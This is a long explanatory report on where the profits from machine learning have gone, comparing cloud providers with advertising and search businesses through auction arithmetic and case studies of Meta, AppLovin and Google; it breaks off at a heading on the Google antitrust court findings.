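# Where the economic returns to AI and machine learning have come from, beyond selling cloud compute

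## The dispute over who profits from machine learning

Machine learning is a set of methods for finding patterns in data and using them to make predictions, such as whether a person will click on an advertisement, which film a subscriber will watch next, or what word should follow in a sentence. Generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code, has drawn most of the attention and money since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle are together spending roughly $800 billion on AI in 2026, according to Axios' *We still don't know how, or if, AI makes money*. The dispute is over which businesses have made money from machine learning after years of such investment.

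Some analysts hold that cloud providers, which rent out computing, keep most of the value. Others hold that most of the profit so far has gone to companies that built machine learning into products they already had, above all advertising, search and recommendation, and that these companies earned much of it before generative AI was a business.

### The layers of the industry

Money spent on AI passes along a chain of businesses, each of which supplies the next.

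| Layer | What it sells | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Chip makers | Processors that train and run models | Nvidia |
| Cloud providers | Computing by the hour, with storage and software around it | Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud; AI specialists such as CoreWeave |
| Model developers | Access to general AI models, by subscription or by volume of use | OpenAI, Anthropic |
| Businesses that use models | Their own goods and services, which models improve or make cheaper | Banks, retailers, software firms, Meta |
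| End users | Nothing; they pay with money or attention | Consumers, employees |

Analysts divide the AI supply chain differently. Gambacorta and Shreeti (2025), economists at the Bank for International Settlements, treat training data as a separate layer, and some investors start the chain further down, with power plants. Revenue at the bottom of the chain is very large. Nvidia's data-centre business took in $107.6 billion in one quarter of 2026, according to the venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz in *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals* (2026).

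Central Banking's *US firms dominate entire AI supply chains* reports, from a later study by the same bank, that the largest companies also work in several layers at once. Google designs chips, rents out computing, trains models and uses those models to rank search results and sell advertisements. People who argue over whether cloud or advertising has profited more are therefore often comparing two divisions of one firm. Meta is a simpler case because it has no cloud business and, as Axios notes, mostly applies its AI spending to its existing products. This is embedded machine learning, which improves a product or process but isn't sold separately.

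### The case for the cloud providers

The first claim took its current form in *Who Owns the Generative AI Platform?* (2023), an essay from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Bornstein, Appenzeller and Casado drew on meetings with dozens of founders and operators and concluded that infrastructure vendors were capturing "the majority of dollars flowing through the stack". Application companies were growing fast but struggled to keep customers, and most model developers had yet to reach large commercial scale.

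The essay's arithmetic is rougher than its conclusion. It estimated that application companies spent 20 to 40 per cent of their revenue on running models and adapting them to customers. They paid some of this directly to cloud providers and some to model developers, who spent about half of their own revenue on cloud computing. The essay concluded that cloud providers received 10 to 20 per cent of all generative AI revenue. That range is right if every payment goes through a model developer first. Direct payments would raise it towards 40 per cent, which is still less than half. The original claim reaches a majority only by also counting investors' money and chip sales. Start-ups had raised venture capital to train models and, in early rounds, spent up to 80 or 90 per cent of it with cloud providers. The chip sales were those of Nvidia, which the essay called perhaps the biggest winner of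 all.

The strongest version of the argument that the evidence of 2026 supports is that nobody knows which model or application will win, but every contender must buy computing, so the seller gets paid regardless. Anthropic spent 55 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 on computing and infrastructure, according to 字母榜's *AI红利究竟被谁吃了？* (2026), a Chinese business report, and it owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimum payments in later years even for capacity it doesn't use. Customers also find it hard to leave a cloud provider. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) lists the reasons: moving very large stores of data is slow and costly, firms build a provider's services into their networks, identity checks and compliance systems over many years, and rivals need years to obtain government security authorisations. Switching models, by contrast, can be as simple as sending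 requests to a different address.

Gahntz (2026), in *Who Wins AI?*, reaches a similar conclusion by constructing four possible markets, which differ in how interchangeable models become and how much capital a competitive model takes to build. Model developers earn oligopoly profits only in the market where models stay distinct and expensive. Application companies do well where models are cheap and alike. Providers of computing and chips win in all four, so the analysis again groups clouds with chip makers. Gahntz reasons from market structure and does not estimate how likely each scenario is.

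There are good reasons to doubt that the cloud providers' position will last. Bornstein and colleagues themselves pointed out that an Nvidia processor is the same wherever one rents it, and that most AI workloads need no attached database, so they are easier to move to the cheapest seller than ordinary business software. Much of the demand also comes from two customers. An HSBC analyst quoted by Axios in August 2026 estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic accounted for about half of the outstanding AI-related orders at Oracle, Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet. Both companies relied on continuing investment to keep spending, so part of the cloud providers' AI income still came indirectly from investors, as it had in 2023.

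In *AI Value Capture*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Nishball, Patel and Cheang (2026) agree that infrastructure took all the value from 2023 to 2025 but argue that model developers are taking it now. Their main example is Anthropic, whose run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) rose from $9 billion to more than $44 billion in the first months of 2026. Its gross margin on running models (the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers) rose from 38 per cent to over 70 per cent. For the earlier period they point mostly to share prices, and the companies they name were not cloud providers but makers of chips, memory or power equipment, or electricity generators.

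In *The commoditization of AI models and compute*, written for RBC Wealth Management, Frawley (2026) argues that the businesses that use AI well will be the winners, contrary to what he describes as the prevailing view that owners of models and computing will capture most of the value. As models converge in ability, he expects customers to send routine work to the cheapest one, as the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase already does, and computing to become like oil or electricity, essential but only modestly profitable. His examples are weaker than his argument. JPMorgan Chase's estimate of over $1 billion from coding tools is of "potential" value, not reported profit, and when a Deere sprayer cuts herbicide use by nearly 60 per cent, the saving goes first to the farmer. The economist Torsten Slok, whom 字母榜 cites, found that profit margins had kept rising at America's seven largest technology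 companies, with no similar improvement among the other 493 in the S&P 500.

### The case for advertising, search and recommendation

Andreessen Horowitz also published the rival claim, seven months after the first, and Martin Casado co-wrote both. In *The Economic Case for Generative AI and Foundation Models*, Casado and Wang (2023) wrote that AI had over the years "made a lot of money for the businesses able to deploy it effectively", and that most of the gains had gone to large incumbents such as Google and Meta.

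Casado and Wang argue that earlier AI products often had to be right even in rare cases, and that each further gain in accuracy cost far more than the last. In their hypothetical example, a cherry-picking robot that is 80 per cent accurate costs $20 million to build, and one that is 95 per cent accurate costs $1 billion. Start-ups used human workers to make up for the missing accuracy, which kept margins low. Casado and Wang add that the technology mostly complemented products that incumbents already sold, so it gave newcomers few openings. The accuracy problem largely doesn't apply to advertising and recommendation, since a poor film suggestion does little harm, but they do not make that point. They also give no figure for what the incumbents earned. They were contrasting earlier AI with generative AI, which they argued would favour new companies, and their firm invests in new companies.

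Later writers have put the claim more bluntly. Quartz reported that Meta made more than $18 billion in a single quarter, and attributed the gains to the recommendation algorithms that had steered its advertising for years, saying that generative AI contributed little. In Fortune (2024), Kjell Carlsson of the software company Domino Data Lab said that predictive machine learning was delivering a return across business generally before generative AI came along. Forrester's *GenAI Is Rebuilding Search, And Google is Still Winning* credits decades of machine learning with strengthening Google's search business, whose revenue rose 19 per cent in the first quarter of 2026.

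None of these statements establishes how much of a company's profit is due to its algorithm. Meta also has billions of users, a sales operation and few rivals of its size. It would have earned some of the $18 billion even with a much cruder way of choosing advertisements, and the dispute is over how much.

### What each side is counting

Much of the dispute comes from using the same words for different quantities. Bornstein and colleagues wrote about generative AI alone, while Casado and Wang described what came before it. Both can be right, because a cloud provider might take the largest share of generative AI revenue and still have earned less from machine learning than an advertising platform has from two decades of ranking.

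Revenue and profit also give different winners. *Closing the Gap*, by the market research firm TBR, estimates that AI servers and systems brought in about $235 billion in 2025, AI cloud services under $50 billion and AI services such as those of OpenAI about $25 billion. By revenue, cloud providers come a distant second to hardware makers. Operating income is a measure of profit that subtracts the costs of running the business from revenue, before interest, tax and investment gains. It can still make a company look better off during a building boom, because firms spread the cost of capital expenditure, their spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips, over several years. AWS reported an operating margin of 39 per cent in mid-2026, but Amazon as a whole spent $42.4 billion more on operations and capital expenditure than its operations brought in over the twelve months to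 September.

A calculation by Tunguz (2026), in *Who Captures the Most Margin in AI?*, shows clearly how the answer depends on method. He converts each layer's prices into dollars per watt of computing per year and divides up the gross profit: 40 per cent to applications, 28 per cent to specialist clouds, 24 per cent to the firms that run models for others, and the small remainder to data-centre landlords and power. Tunguz assumes the first figure: he has applications keep 40 per cent of what customers pay, and since his shares add up to that whole payment, the result is also 40 per cent. The cloud figure leaves out chip depreciation. At CoreWeave, one of his main sources, depreciation and amortisation took more than half of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and the company made a net loss. Chip makers do not appear as a layer, and their profit is part of the cost that the calculation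 omits.

Who appears to profit most from machine learning can also depend on whether one measures total revenue or its growth. A ranking system that an advertising company installed ten years ago may still bring in extra revenue every year, yet it adds nothing to this year's growth rate. New cloud contracts add to growth immediately, so anyone who looks for the effect of machine learning in the latest quarter's increase will tend to find it in the cloud.

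A technology can benefit society greatly while earning little for the companies that sell it. Value capture is the share of the total benefit that one party keeps as profit. Much of the benefit may instead go to users as consumer surplus, the gap between what people would pay and what they do pay. If a user would have paid $20 a month for a free search engine, the consumer surplus is $20 a month.

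Who has made money from machine learning depends on its return, which is the extra profit a business earns by using or selling it, after costs, compared with doing without it. Incremental revenue is the revenue a business would not have earned without the thing being measured. The standard way to measure it is an A/B test, which randomly gives users one of two versions and compares the outcomes. Suppose a platform earns $1.00 per user with its old advertising model and $1.02 with a new one. The incremental revenue is two cents per user, and the return is two cents minus the cost per user of building and running the new model. The test doesn't measure how much of the original dollar came from earlier models. To measure longer-run effects, companies sometimes keep a holdout group of users who stay on an old version or see no advertisements for months.

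Published accounts cannot replace such experiments. Axios points out that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta do not separately report the sales and profits from their AI data centres. The cloud divisions that contain some of these centres also sell a lot of ordinary computing.

### Why inventors often earn less than their suppliers and customers

Economists considered a version of this dispute long before the current boom. In *Profiting from technological innovation*, Teece (1986) sought to explain who profits from an innovation. A revised version of the paper, *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, collects cases in which the pioneer lost. The British company EMI developed the CAT scanner, the greatest advance in radiology since X-rays, and introduced it in the United States in 1973. EMI lost the lead within six years and had left the business by the eighth year. IBM's personal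 computer, by contrast, dominated its market although it contained little advanced technology.

Teece's explanation begins with how easily others can copy an invention. An inventor can usually profit when a patent or a secret protects the invention well, as with the formula for Coca-Cola syrup. Teece's example of an invention that is almost impossible to protect is the simplex method, an algorithm for solving optimisation problems. When copying is easy, profit depends on complementary assets, which are the other things a firm needs to turn know-how into sales, such as manufacturing, distribution, service and related technology. Some of these assets are generic, like a factory that could make any running shoe. Their owners have little bargaining power because an innovator can go elsewhere. Other assets are specialised to the innovation and hard to replace.

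Suppose a better method of choosing advertisements would add $100 million to a platform's profit, and a dozen teams could each build it for $5 million. Competition between the teams would push the price towards $5 million, and the platform would keep nearly all of the remaining $95 million. If instead only one team could build it and a dozen equivalent platforms were bidding for it, most of the gain would go to the team.

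Cloud providers and model developers disagree about which asset is scarce, and both can find support for their view. For cloud providers it is data-centre capacity, which was scarce in late 2026. By Tunguz's estimate, CoreWeave's prices for new multi-year contracts were then more than double what its existing fleet earned. If supply catches up, that capacity will become close to a generic asset. Model developers depend on their models being hard to copy. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) argues that many AI capabilities are easy to imitate, since any general model can summarise, classify or draft. Nishball and colleagues reply that freely downloadable models remain noticeably worse at real work. Even the developer of a superior model may not capture much of the profit it creates. *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (2026) observes that if a model helps a company discover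 a successful drug, its developer might collect royalties or only usage fees. The outcome depends partly on who controls the assets needed to bring the drug to market.

Teece later applied the argument to machine learning in *Profiting from innovation in the digital economy* (2018), writing that pioneers of such widely useful technologies typically extract "only a tiny fraction of the value". Deep learning software was often free to download, so a firm that wanted to profit from it needed large quantities of good data and a distinct product or service. His examples of deep learning in use included Google's search engine and online retailers' recommendation systems. By the same reasoning, the return to deep learning is hard to isolate, because a company with that much data and that many customers would have earned a good deal from them with a simpler algorithm.

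## Advertising: predicting clicks and purchases

Predictions produce revenue more directly in advertising than in most other uses of machine learning. Online platforms usually let advertisers pay for results such as clicks or purchases, so a platform must estimate how a particular person will respond to an ad to know what the space is worth. A better estimate can raise revenue from the same page and user.

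### How a platform chooses an advertisement

Platforms mostly predict click-through rates and conversions. The click-through rate is the share of an advertisement's appearances that lead to a click. A conversion is an action the advertiser wants, such as a purchase or a sign-up, and it often happens later, on the advertiser's own website.

When someone opens an app, the platform holds an auction for the advertising space in less than a second. The auction starts with retrieval, a rough first selection. At Meta a fast model picks a few thousand ads from tens of millions, as Meta (2024) explained in an engineering post, because larger models would take too long to examine them all. The larger models then predict how likely this person is to click on each remaining ad, or to buy what it offers. The platform multiplies each advertiser's bid by the predicted rate, which gives the expected value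 of showing the ad once. The ad with the highest expected value wins, and its advertiser pays the least that would still have won:

price per click = (runner-up's bid × runner-up's predicted rate) ÷ winner's predicted rate

Suppose ad A has a bid of $2 a click and a click-through rate of 1 per cent, while ad B has a bid of $1 and a rate of 3 per cent. Over 1,000 views, the ranking rule changes the result as follows.

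| Ranking rule | Winner | Price per click | Clicks | Platform revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bid alone | A | $1.00 | 10 | $10 |
| Bid × click-through rate | B | $0.67 | 30 | $20 |

If the platform ranks ads by bid alone, advertiser A wins and has to match advertiser B's bid of $1 a click. If the platform also counts the click-through rate, A's bid is worth 2 cents a view and B's is worth 3 cents, so B wins and needs to pay only 67 cents a click to match A's 2 cents a view.

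If each bid equals what a click is worth to that advertiser, A's ten clicks are worth $20 and B's thirty are worth $30. The winning advertiser keeps $10 either way, so the platform gets all of the extra $10. With other bids, the advertiser would keep some of the gain.

In practice, Meta also adds a score for the quality of the ad, so an irritating ad needs a higher bid to win. Many advertisers set a budget and a goal and leave the bidding to Meta's software. The arithmetic for purchases is the same as for clicks. If an advertiser will pay $40 for a sale and a viewer has a one in 2,000 chance of buying, showing the ad is worth 2 cents.

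A platform could get the extra $10 in the example without machine learning, by counting past clicks, finding that people click on B three times as often, and ranking the two ads correctly. Machine learning is useful where counting fails, as with a new ad that has no history or an ad that appeals to only some people. Suppose B advertises running shoes, half the viewers are runners who click on it 6 per cent of the time, and the other half never click on it. A platform with a model that can tell the two groups apart can show B to the runners and A to everyone else, which raises the total value of the clicks from $30 to $40.

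The platform's revenue nevertheless falls from $20 to $10. A has no rival for the people who don't run, so A pays nothing for them unless the platform sets a minimum price, and B can now win the runners for 33 cents a click. Platforms earn the most from precise prediction when many advertisers compete for each kind of viewer, which favours platforms that already have millions of advertisers.

### What a wrong prediction costs

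In the next table, only the model's predictions change. The bids are the same, and the true click-through rates are still 1 per cent for A and 3 per cent for B.

| Predicted rate for A | Predicted rate for B | Winner | Price per click | Revenue per 1,000 views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | B | $0.67 | $20.00 |
| 1% | 1.5% | A | $1.50 | $15.00 |
| 4% | 3% | A | $0.75 | $7.50 |
| 1% | 4% | B | $0.50 | $15.00 |
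| 1% | 2.5% | B | $0.80 | $24.00 |

If the model underrates B at 1.5 per cent, A wins the space and the platform loses a quarter of its revenue. Overrating A at 4 per cent is worse, because the platform sets a low price per click in the expectation of forty clicks and gets only ten. It then earns less than if it had ignored click-through rates altogether. An error changes the price even when the right ad wins, so B pays too little if the model rates it at 4 per cent.

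An error can also raise revenue for a time. If the model underrates B at 2.5 per cent, B still wins but pays 80 cents a click instead of 67, and the platform earns $24. Advertisers who notice that their results cost more will lower their bids or leave. A company that judges a new model by its first few weeks of revenue can therefore mistake an overcharge for an improvement. This is why engineers want predictions to be well calibrated, meaning that about 3 per cent of the views given a 3 per cent chance of a click do lead to one.

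### From logistic regression to very large models

McMahan, Holt, Sculley and colleagues described how Google made these predictions in *Ad Click Prediction* (2013). Their method was logistic regression, which gives a weight to each fact about the ad, the person's search and the setting. The model adds up the weights that apply to get a total, z, and converts it into a probability:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

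A total of −3.5, for example, gives a predicted click-through rate of about 2.9 per cent. After each view, the system compares its prediction with what happened and adjusts the weights slightly. Google's version also set most of the weights to exactly zero so that a model covering billions of possible facts would fit in memory. A separate step corrected predictions that tended to be too high or too low.

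Letting each of the model's weights adjust at its own speed cut one measure of ranking error by 11.2 per cent, when the engineers considered 1 per cent a large improvement. The paper doesn't report the effect on revenue.

Logistic regression needs an engineer to specify which combinations of facts matter. If young people in cold cities respond to an ad for boots, the engineer has to add "young and in a cold city" as a separate fact. Neural networks can learn such combinations from data. Facebook published a widely copied design of this kind, DLRM, in 2019. It represents users and items as lists of numbers and learns which users match which items.

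Meta has since rebuilt its advertising system around three components. One, Andromeda, handles retrieval. Another, Lattice, which Meta introduced in 2023, merges many specialised prediction models into fewer, larger ones that learn from several apps and advertising goals at once. Meta removed about 100 models this way, according to the trade publication PPC Land.

The third component, GEM (Generative Ads Recommendation Model), predicts how people will respond to advertisements and, despite its name, doesn't write them. Its design borrows from large language models, so Meta's experience doesn't fit neatly into the distinction commentators draw between generative AI and older predictive methods. Meta (2025) explained that clicks and purchases are hard to learn from because they are rare compared with the billions of times a day that people encounter ads. GEM therefore uses long histories, of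 up to thousands of actions per person, and applies behaviour in one app to improve predictions in another. For example, what people do with video ads on Instagram can improve the choice of ads in Facebook's feed.

GEM is too large to run for every advertisement, so Meta uses it to train hundreds of smaller models that make the live predictions. The smaller models learn partly by imitating GEM's output, a technique called knowledge distillation. GEM's predictions can be out of date by the time a smaller model learns from them, so an extra component corrects them using the most recent clicks and purchases. Meta also tries to use more computing only where the extra revenue from a better prediction exceeds the cost of making it. A system that Meta (2026) described in March sends each request to a larger or smaller model, depending on what the company knows about the person and what they seem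 to want.

### The gains that Meta reports

On 28 October 2026 Meta credited better ad ranking with raising clicks on Facebook ads by 8.3 per cent and conversions by 15.7 per cent in the second quarter. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta says its expanded processing capacity is driving ad results*, quotes the statement, which names no baseline. The comparison could be with the previous quarter's system, the system of a year earlier, or a holdout group, and these would be very different achievements. If both figures share a baseline, conversions per click rose by about 7 per cent, so roughly half the gain in conversions came from more clicks and half from clicks being more likely to lead to a purchase or sign-up.

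Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Meta's Generative Ads Model (GEM)*, credited GEM with 18.9 per cent more conversions and a 12 per cent higher click-through rate across Meta's apps. Rijo (2026), in *Meta says its GEM ads model lifted conversions 18.9% across its apps*, pointed out that Meta's engineers did not say what they had compared GEM with, over what period, whether the figures came from A/B tests, or how they had averaged across advertisers. The engineers also reported gains of 5.8 per cent on Facebook and 4.1 per cent on Instagram for "targeted users", without defining the term or explaining whether these gains were part of the 18.9 per cent.

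Meta's earlier claims were smaller and easier to interpret. Meta credited the launch of GEM with 5 per cent more conversions on Instagram and 3 per cent more on Facebook's feed in the second quarter of 2025. Rijo recounts that Meta reported 3.5 per cent more ad clicks on Facebook and just over 1 per cent more conversions on Instagram for the last quarter of that year.

Engineers at two Chinese platforms have published more useful evidence. *Generative Recommendation for Large-Scale Advertising* (Xue, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a new model at the video company Kuaishou. In A/B tests, it raised advertising revenue by up to 4.2 per cent over the company's existing deep learning recommendation model (DLRM) system. The result has a named baseline and measures revenue directly, but 4.2 per cent is the highest figure, not the average.

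*LFM4Ads* (2025) reports that a large advertising model for Weixin, the Chinese messaging service, raised gross merchandise volume (normally the total value of goods sold) by 2.45 per cent. Better prediction of purchases produced a gain of 1.33 per cent, compared with 0.18 per cent from better prediction of clicks. The platform's own revenue can grow at a different rate from sales volume.

A gain of a few per cent is worth a lot to a large platform. One per cent of Meta's advertising revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $630 million, and a model costs about as much to develop for a small company as for a large one. But a gain in conversions doesn't always produce an equal gain in revenue. If sales rise by 15.7 per cent, an advertiser who pays a fixed price per sale will spend 15.7 per cent more, while one with a fixed monthly budget will spend the same and get more sales for it.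 The platform profits from the second advertiser's extra sales only if that advertiser raises its budget in response, or if competing advertisers see similar results and bid prices up.

Meta reported that businesses that followed its AI assistant's recommendations got nearly 5 per cent more conversions at the same cost and increased their advertising by 9 per cent, compared with similar businesses that did not, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026). The advice may not explain all of the increase in advertising, because businesses chose whether to follow it, and a firm that is about to expand is more likely both to look for advice and to spend more.

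Investors often cite the amount of advertising that passes through Advantage+, Meta's set of automated tools. An advertiser supplies a budget, a goal and some pictures, and the software chooses the audience, the placement and the bid. PPC Land reported that in October 2025 Meta put the annual run rate of its fully automated tools at more than $60 billion. That was about 30 per cent of Meta's advertising revenue at the time.

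The $60 billion run rate counts what advertisers spend through Meta's automated tools. If a shoe company moves a $1 million campaign from manual settings to Advantage+, the run rate rises by $1 million, but Meta's revenue may not change. Meta has also made automation the default for many campaigns, which raises the figure even if the tools work no better than manual settings. The figure also leaves out machine learning's contribution to manual campaigns, where the same ranking models choose the ads.

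### Meta's third quarter of 2026

Meta's accounts for the quarter to 30 September 2026 show that its advertising business grew strongly but its profit margin halved. Amounts in the table are in billions of dollars.

| | Third quarter 2025 | Third quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising revenue | 50.08 | 63.06 |
| Total revenue | 51.24 | 64.60 |
| Costs and expenses | 30.71 | 51.61 |
| Charge for the August 2026 legal agreement | none | 9.89 |
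| Operating income | 20.54 | 12.99 |
| Operating margin | 40% | 20% |
| Operating margin without the charge | 40% | 35% |
| Capital expenditure | 19.37 | 34.91 |

Meta's advertising revenue rose 26 per cent. The company showed 10 per cent more ads and charged 14 per cent more per ad on average, which together account for the rise, allowing for rounding. Machine learning can raise both. Better recommendations of posts and videos keep people in the apps longer, so Meta can show them more ads, and better predictions of purchases make each ad shown worth more to advertisers.

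The number of ads and the price per ad can also rise for reasons other than AI. The number of people using Meta's apps each day rose by 3 per cent, and a platform can show more ads per hour. Prices can rise because of inflation, exchange-rate changes or competition between advertisers, or because a larger share of the ads goes to countries where advertising costs more. Revenue had also grown by 26 per cent a year earlier, when the number of ads rose 14 per cent and the price 10 per cent. So although Meta was reporting much larger conversion gains by late 2026, its advertising revenue was growing no faster in percentage terms. Meta said its AI systems helped engagement and sales in the quarter but, as EconoTimes noted, did not specify how much of the increase came from them.

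A legal charge accounts for about 15 of the 20 percentage points by which Meta's operating margin fell. Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026) reports that Meta booked $9.89 billion for an agreement with state attorneys general over social media and teenagers' mental health. Without that charge, operating income would have been about $22.88 billion, higher than a year earlier, and the margin would have been about 35 per cent.

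The other five points came from costs that grew faster than sales. Excluding the charge, costs rose by about $11 billion, or 36 per cent. A year earlier, Meta (2025) had forecast that infrastructure would be the largest source of cost growth in 2026, followed by pay, particularly for AI specialists. The infrastructure costs included rented cloud computing and depreciation (the yearly share of what Meta paid for long-lived assets).

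Given the forecast, AI is the most likely reason for most of the $11 billion, but the total also includes ordinary pay and other running costs. Any severance for departing staff, a one-off cost like the legal charge, would also have to be subtracted before the remainder could count as the cost of AI.

Even a precise figure for Meta's AI costs would not be enough to calculate the return to machine learning in advertising, because Meta uses the same data centres to rank ads, recommend videos and develop Muse, its family of general AI models and assistants. Muse had brought in little revenue by then. Spending on other products can also hide a high margin in advertising. In the third quarter of 2025, for example, Meta's virtual reality and smart-glasses division lost $4.43 billion. Without that division, the company's operating margin would have been about 49 per cent instead of 40.

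Most of the quarter's $34.91 billion of capital expenditure has also not yet been deducted from profit, although it reduced cash immediately. Free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capital expenditure, fell from $10.6 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to minus $2.1 billion a year later.

### What happened when platforms lost data

Revenue grows for many reasons, so cases in which a prediction system suddenly got worse are often more informative. In those cases, the platform keeps its users, sales staff and market position while its predictions get worse.

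The largest such case began in April 2021, when Apple released version 14.5 of the iPhone's operating system. Apps now had to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites, and many people refused. Meta had relied on this tracking to learn who bought something after seeing an ad. In February 2022 its finance chief, David Wehner, told investors that Apple's changes would reduce that year's revenue by on the order of $10 billion. Meta's revenue for 2022 was $116.6 billion, 1 per cent less than in 2021 and its first annual decline. Meta showed 18 per cent more ads than in 2021, but the average price per ad fell by 16 per cent.

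If Wehner's estimate was right, Meta lost about 8 per cent of the revenue it would otherwise have earned. The estimate was Meta's own, made during a public argument with Apple. In 2022 Meta was also losing users' attention to TikTok, the dollar was strong, advertisers were cautious, and the company was moving people towards short videos that earned less per minute than its older formats. Apple's change made Meta's predictions worse and also made it harder for advertisers to see which sales had followed from their ads. Some may have cut their spending because they could no longer measure the results, even where the ads worked as well as before.

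Meta's revenue returned to growth in 2023, rising 16 per cent, after the company had invested heavily in models that needed less tracking data. The models were probably not the only cause of the recovery, since Meta told investors that advertisers based in China, including fast-growing online retailers, had contributed five percentage points of that growth.

Unity, whose software places ads in mobile games, disclosed in May 2022 that bad data from a large customer had damaged its targeting model. It estimated that the problem would cost it about $110 million that year, including repairs and delayed improvements, or about a tenth of its 2021 revenue.

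The best evidence on the value of such data comes from an experiment on Facebook and Instagram. Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers*, studied more than 70,000 advertisers who used "offsite" data, which records what people do outside Meta's apps. In an example from the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago, one person buys shoes on a shop's website, and Facebook then shows an ad for the shoes to a second person whom its algorithm rates as similar.

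*Estimating the Value of Offsite Data to Advertisers* (2023), an earlier presentation of the study, describes the design. The researchers used 10 per cent of the traffic of ads whose delivery Meta was optimising for purchases. They randomly withheld the ad from some people, who instead saw the ad that came second in the auction. They then compared purchases by people who could see the ad with purchases by people who could not, to work out how many customers were incremental, meaning they bought because of the ad. For a small share of the traffic, the researchers switched Meta's system from finding people likely to buy to finding people likely to click, which it can learn from behaviour inside Meta's own apps. They again withheld the ad from some people at random and compared the results.

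The median cost per incremental customer was $38.16 with purchase data and would rise to $49.93 without it, an increase of 31 per cent. Losing this data hurt small advertisers disproportionately. Ads that used offsite data also won more long-term customers per dollar. In the earlier presentation, which followed buyers for six months, a long-term customer cost 16 per cent more without the data.

The experiment changed only the outcome that the model learned to predict, from purchases to clicks, and kept the input information the same. Both versions used machine learning, so the 31 per cent measures the advantage of one model over another. The gap between predicting purchases and making no predictions at all is probably larger.

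The result can't be read as a share of Meta's revenue. An advertiser who will pay only a fixed amount for each new customer would have to lower its bids by about 24 per cent after losing the data. If every advertiser did that, prices would fall by a similar amount. But many advertisers don't optimise for purchases, and some would find that their alternatives had worsened too. The researchers warned that prices might adjust and that platforms might develop better methods in the long run. Apple's change was also narrower than the loss they simulated, because it applied only to Apple device users who refused permission. Two of the four researchers worked at Meta, which had an interest in showing that tracking is valuable, but the random assignment and broad sample make the result hard to dismiss.

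Meta uses data that other businesses share about people's activity to personalise ads, and has recently begun using it to personalise their feeds and its AI assistant's replies too, according to EMARKETER's *Meta expands use of off-site data to personalize feeds*.

### AppLovin's new prediction model

AppLovin, which sells advertising inside mobile apps, mainly games, can be easier to interpret than Meta because it is smaller and does fewer things. It has no social network, and its main product is the software that matches ads to players. In the second quarter of 2023 it introduced AXON 2, a prediction engine that estimates how much a player will be worth to an advertiser and bids accordingly.

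Revenue from AppLovin's advertising software was $1.05 billion in 2022, $1.84 billion in 2023 and $3.22 billion in 2024. Revenue from the games it owned was about $1.77 billion, $1.44 billion and $1.49 billion in the same years, so all of the company's revenue growth from 2022 to 2024 came from advertising. The company went from a net loss of $193 million in 2022 to a net profit of $1.58 billion in 2024.

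The timing and size of the change support the view that the model was responsible. The recovery in mobile game advertising after a poor 2022 would not by itself triple one company's revenue in two years. Unity, the closest rival, had no comparable growth.

AppLovin had other advantages, however. It runs MAX, a service through which app makers auction their advertising space, and in early 2022 it bought a competing service, MoPub, from Twitter and moved many of MoPub's customers to MAX. This gave AppLovin more space to bid on and more data about which ads worked, which would have made any prediction model more profitable. Unity was still recovering from its data problem when it angered game developers with a new pricing scheme in September 2023, and some of them threatened to stop using its advertising services.

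In early 2025 several short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, alleged that AppLovin was taking credit for online purchases that people would have made anyway. AppLovin denied this. The dispute was more about its newer business with online shops than its established one with games, where advertisers closely track how much each new player spends and can quickly stop buying ads that don't pay. Those advertisers kept increasing their spending through 2024, which is hard to explain unless AXON 2 was finding them more valuable players. But AppLovin has not published an experiment comparing AXON 2 with its older model, so it is unknown how much of the profit the company would have earned by running the older model on the same enlarged supply of data and advertising space.

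## Web search: better ranking or market power

Google Search raises the same question as AppLovin, on a much larger scale, about how much of the profit comes from better predictions and how much from other advantages. The question went to trial in the United States, where Google argued that people choose it because its results are better. The Justice Department and a group of states argued that Google had also paid to keep rivals away from users.

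### Where learning enters a search engine

A search engine keeps an index, a store of the web pages it has found, arranged for quick look-up. When someone enters a query, the engine works out what the person wants, retrieves pages from the index, ranks them and decides whether to show ads. It uses machine learning at each stage.

Interpreting a query often takes more than the words in it. A Google document in the antitrust case gave the example of "us open", which usually refers to golf in June and tennis in September. The right answer can also depend on where the person is and whether they are using a phone.

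The most useful evidence for ranking is what earlier users clicked. Google's Navboost system, which the court described as "just a giant table", stores 13 months of queries and clicks. It works well for a query that thousands of people have typed, but it contains nothing about a new one. Google has said that it has never seen about 15 per cent of each day's queries before. It added several neural networks that help with unfamiliar queries.

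| System | How it works | What it improved, according to Google |
|---|---|---|
| RankBrain (2015) | Relates unfamiliar words to familiar concepts and adjusts the order of the top results | New and unusual queries |
| BERT (2019), called DeepRank when it ranks pages | Interprets each word in the context of the whole query | About one in ten English queries in the United States |
| RankEmbedBERT | Turns queries and pages into lists of numbers and retrieves pages with a similar meaning, even if they lack the query's words | Rare queries, where understanding language matters most |

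Google illustrated BERT with the query "2019 brazil traveler to usa need a visa". Its older system didn't account for the importance of "to" and returned pages for Americans going to Brazil. Google didn't say what any of these improvements did for revenue.

Last, Google decides whether to show ads. It auctions the space much as Meta does, but it must also judge whether any ad is worth showing, since someone looking up a historical date is unlikely to buy anything. Google said in 2020 that about 80 per cent of searches had no ads at the top of the page.

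Showing more ads doesn't necessarily drive people away. Sahni and Zhang (2020), in *Are Consumers Averse to Sponsored Messages?*, analysed an experiment in which a search engine made ads less prominent for some of 3.3 million US users. Judging by their behaviour, users preferred the version with more prominent ads. One possible reason is that newer websites were more likely to advertise, so the ads may have led people to useful sites that the ordinary ranking placed too low.

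### What the court found

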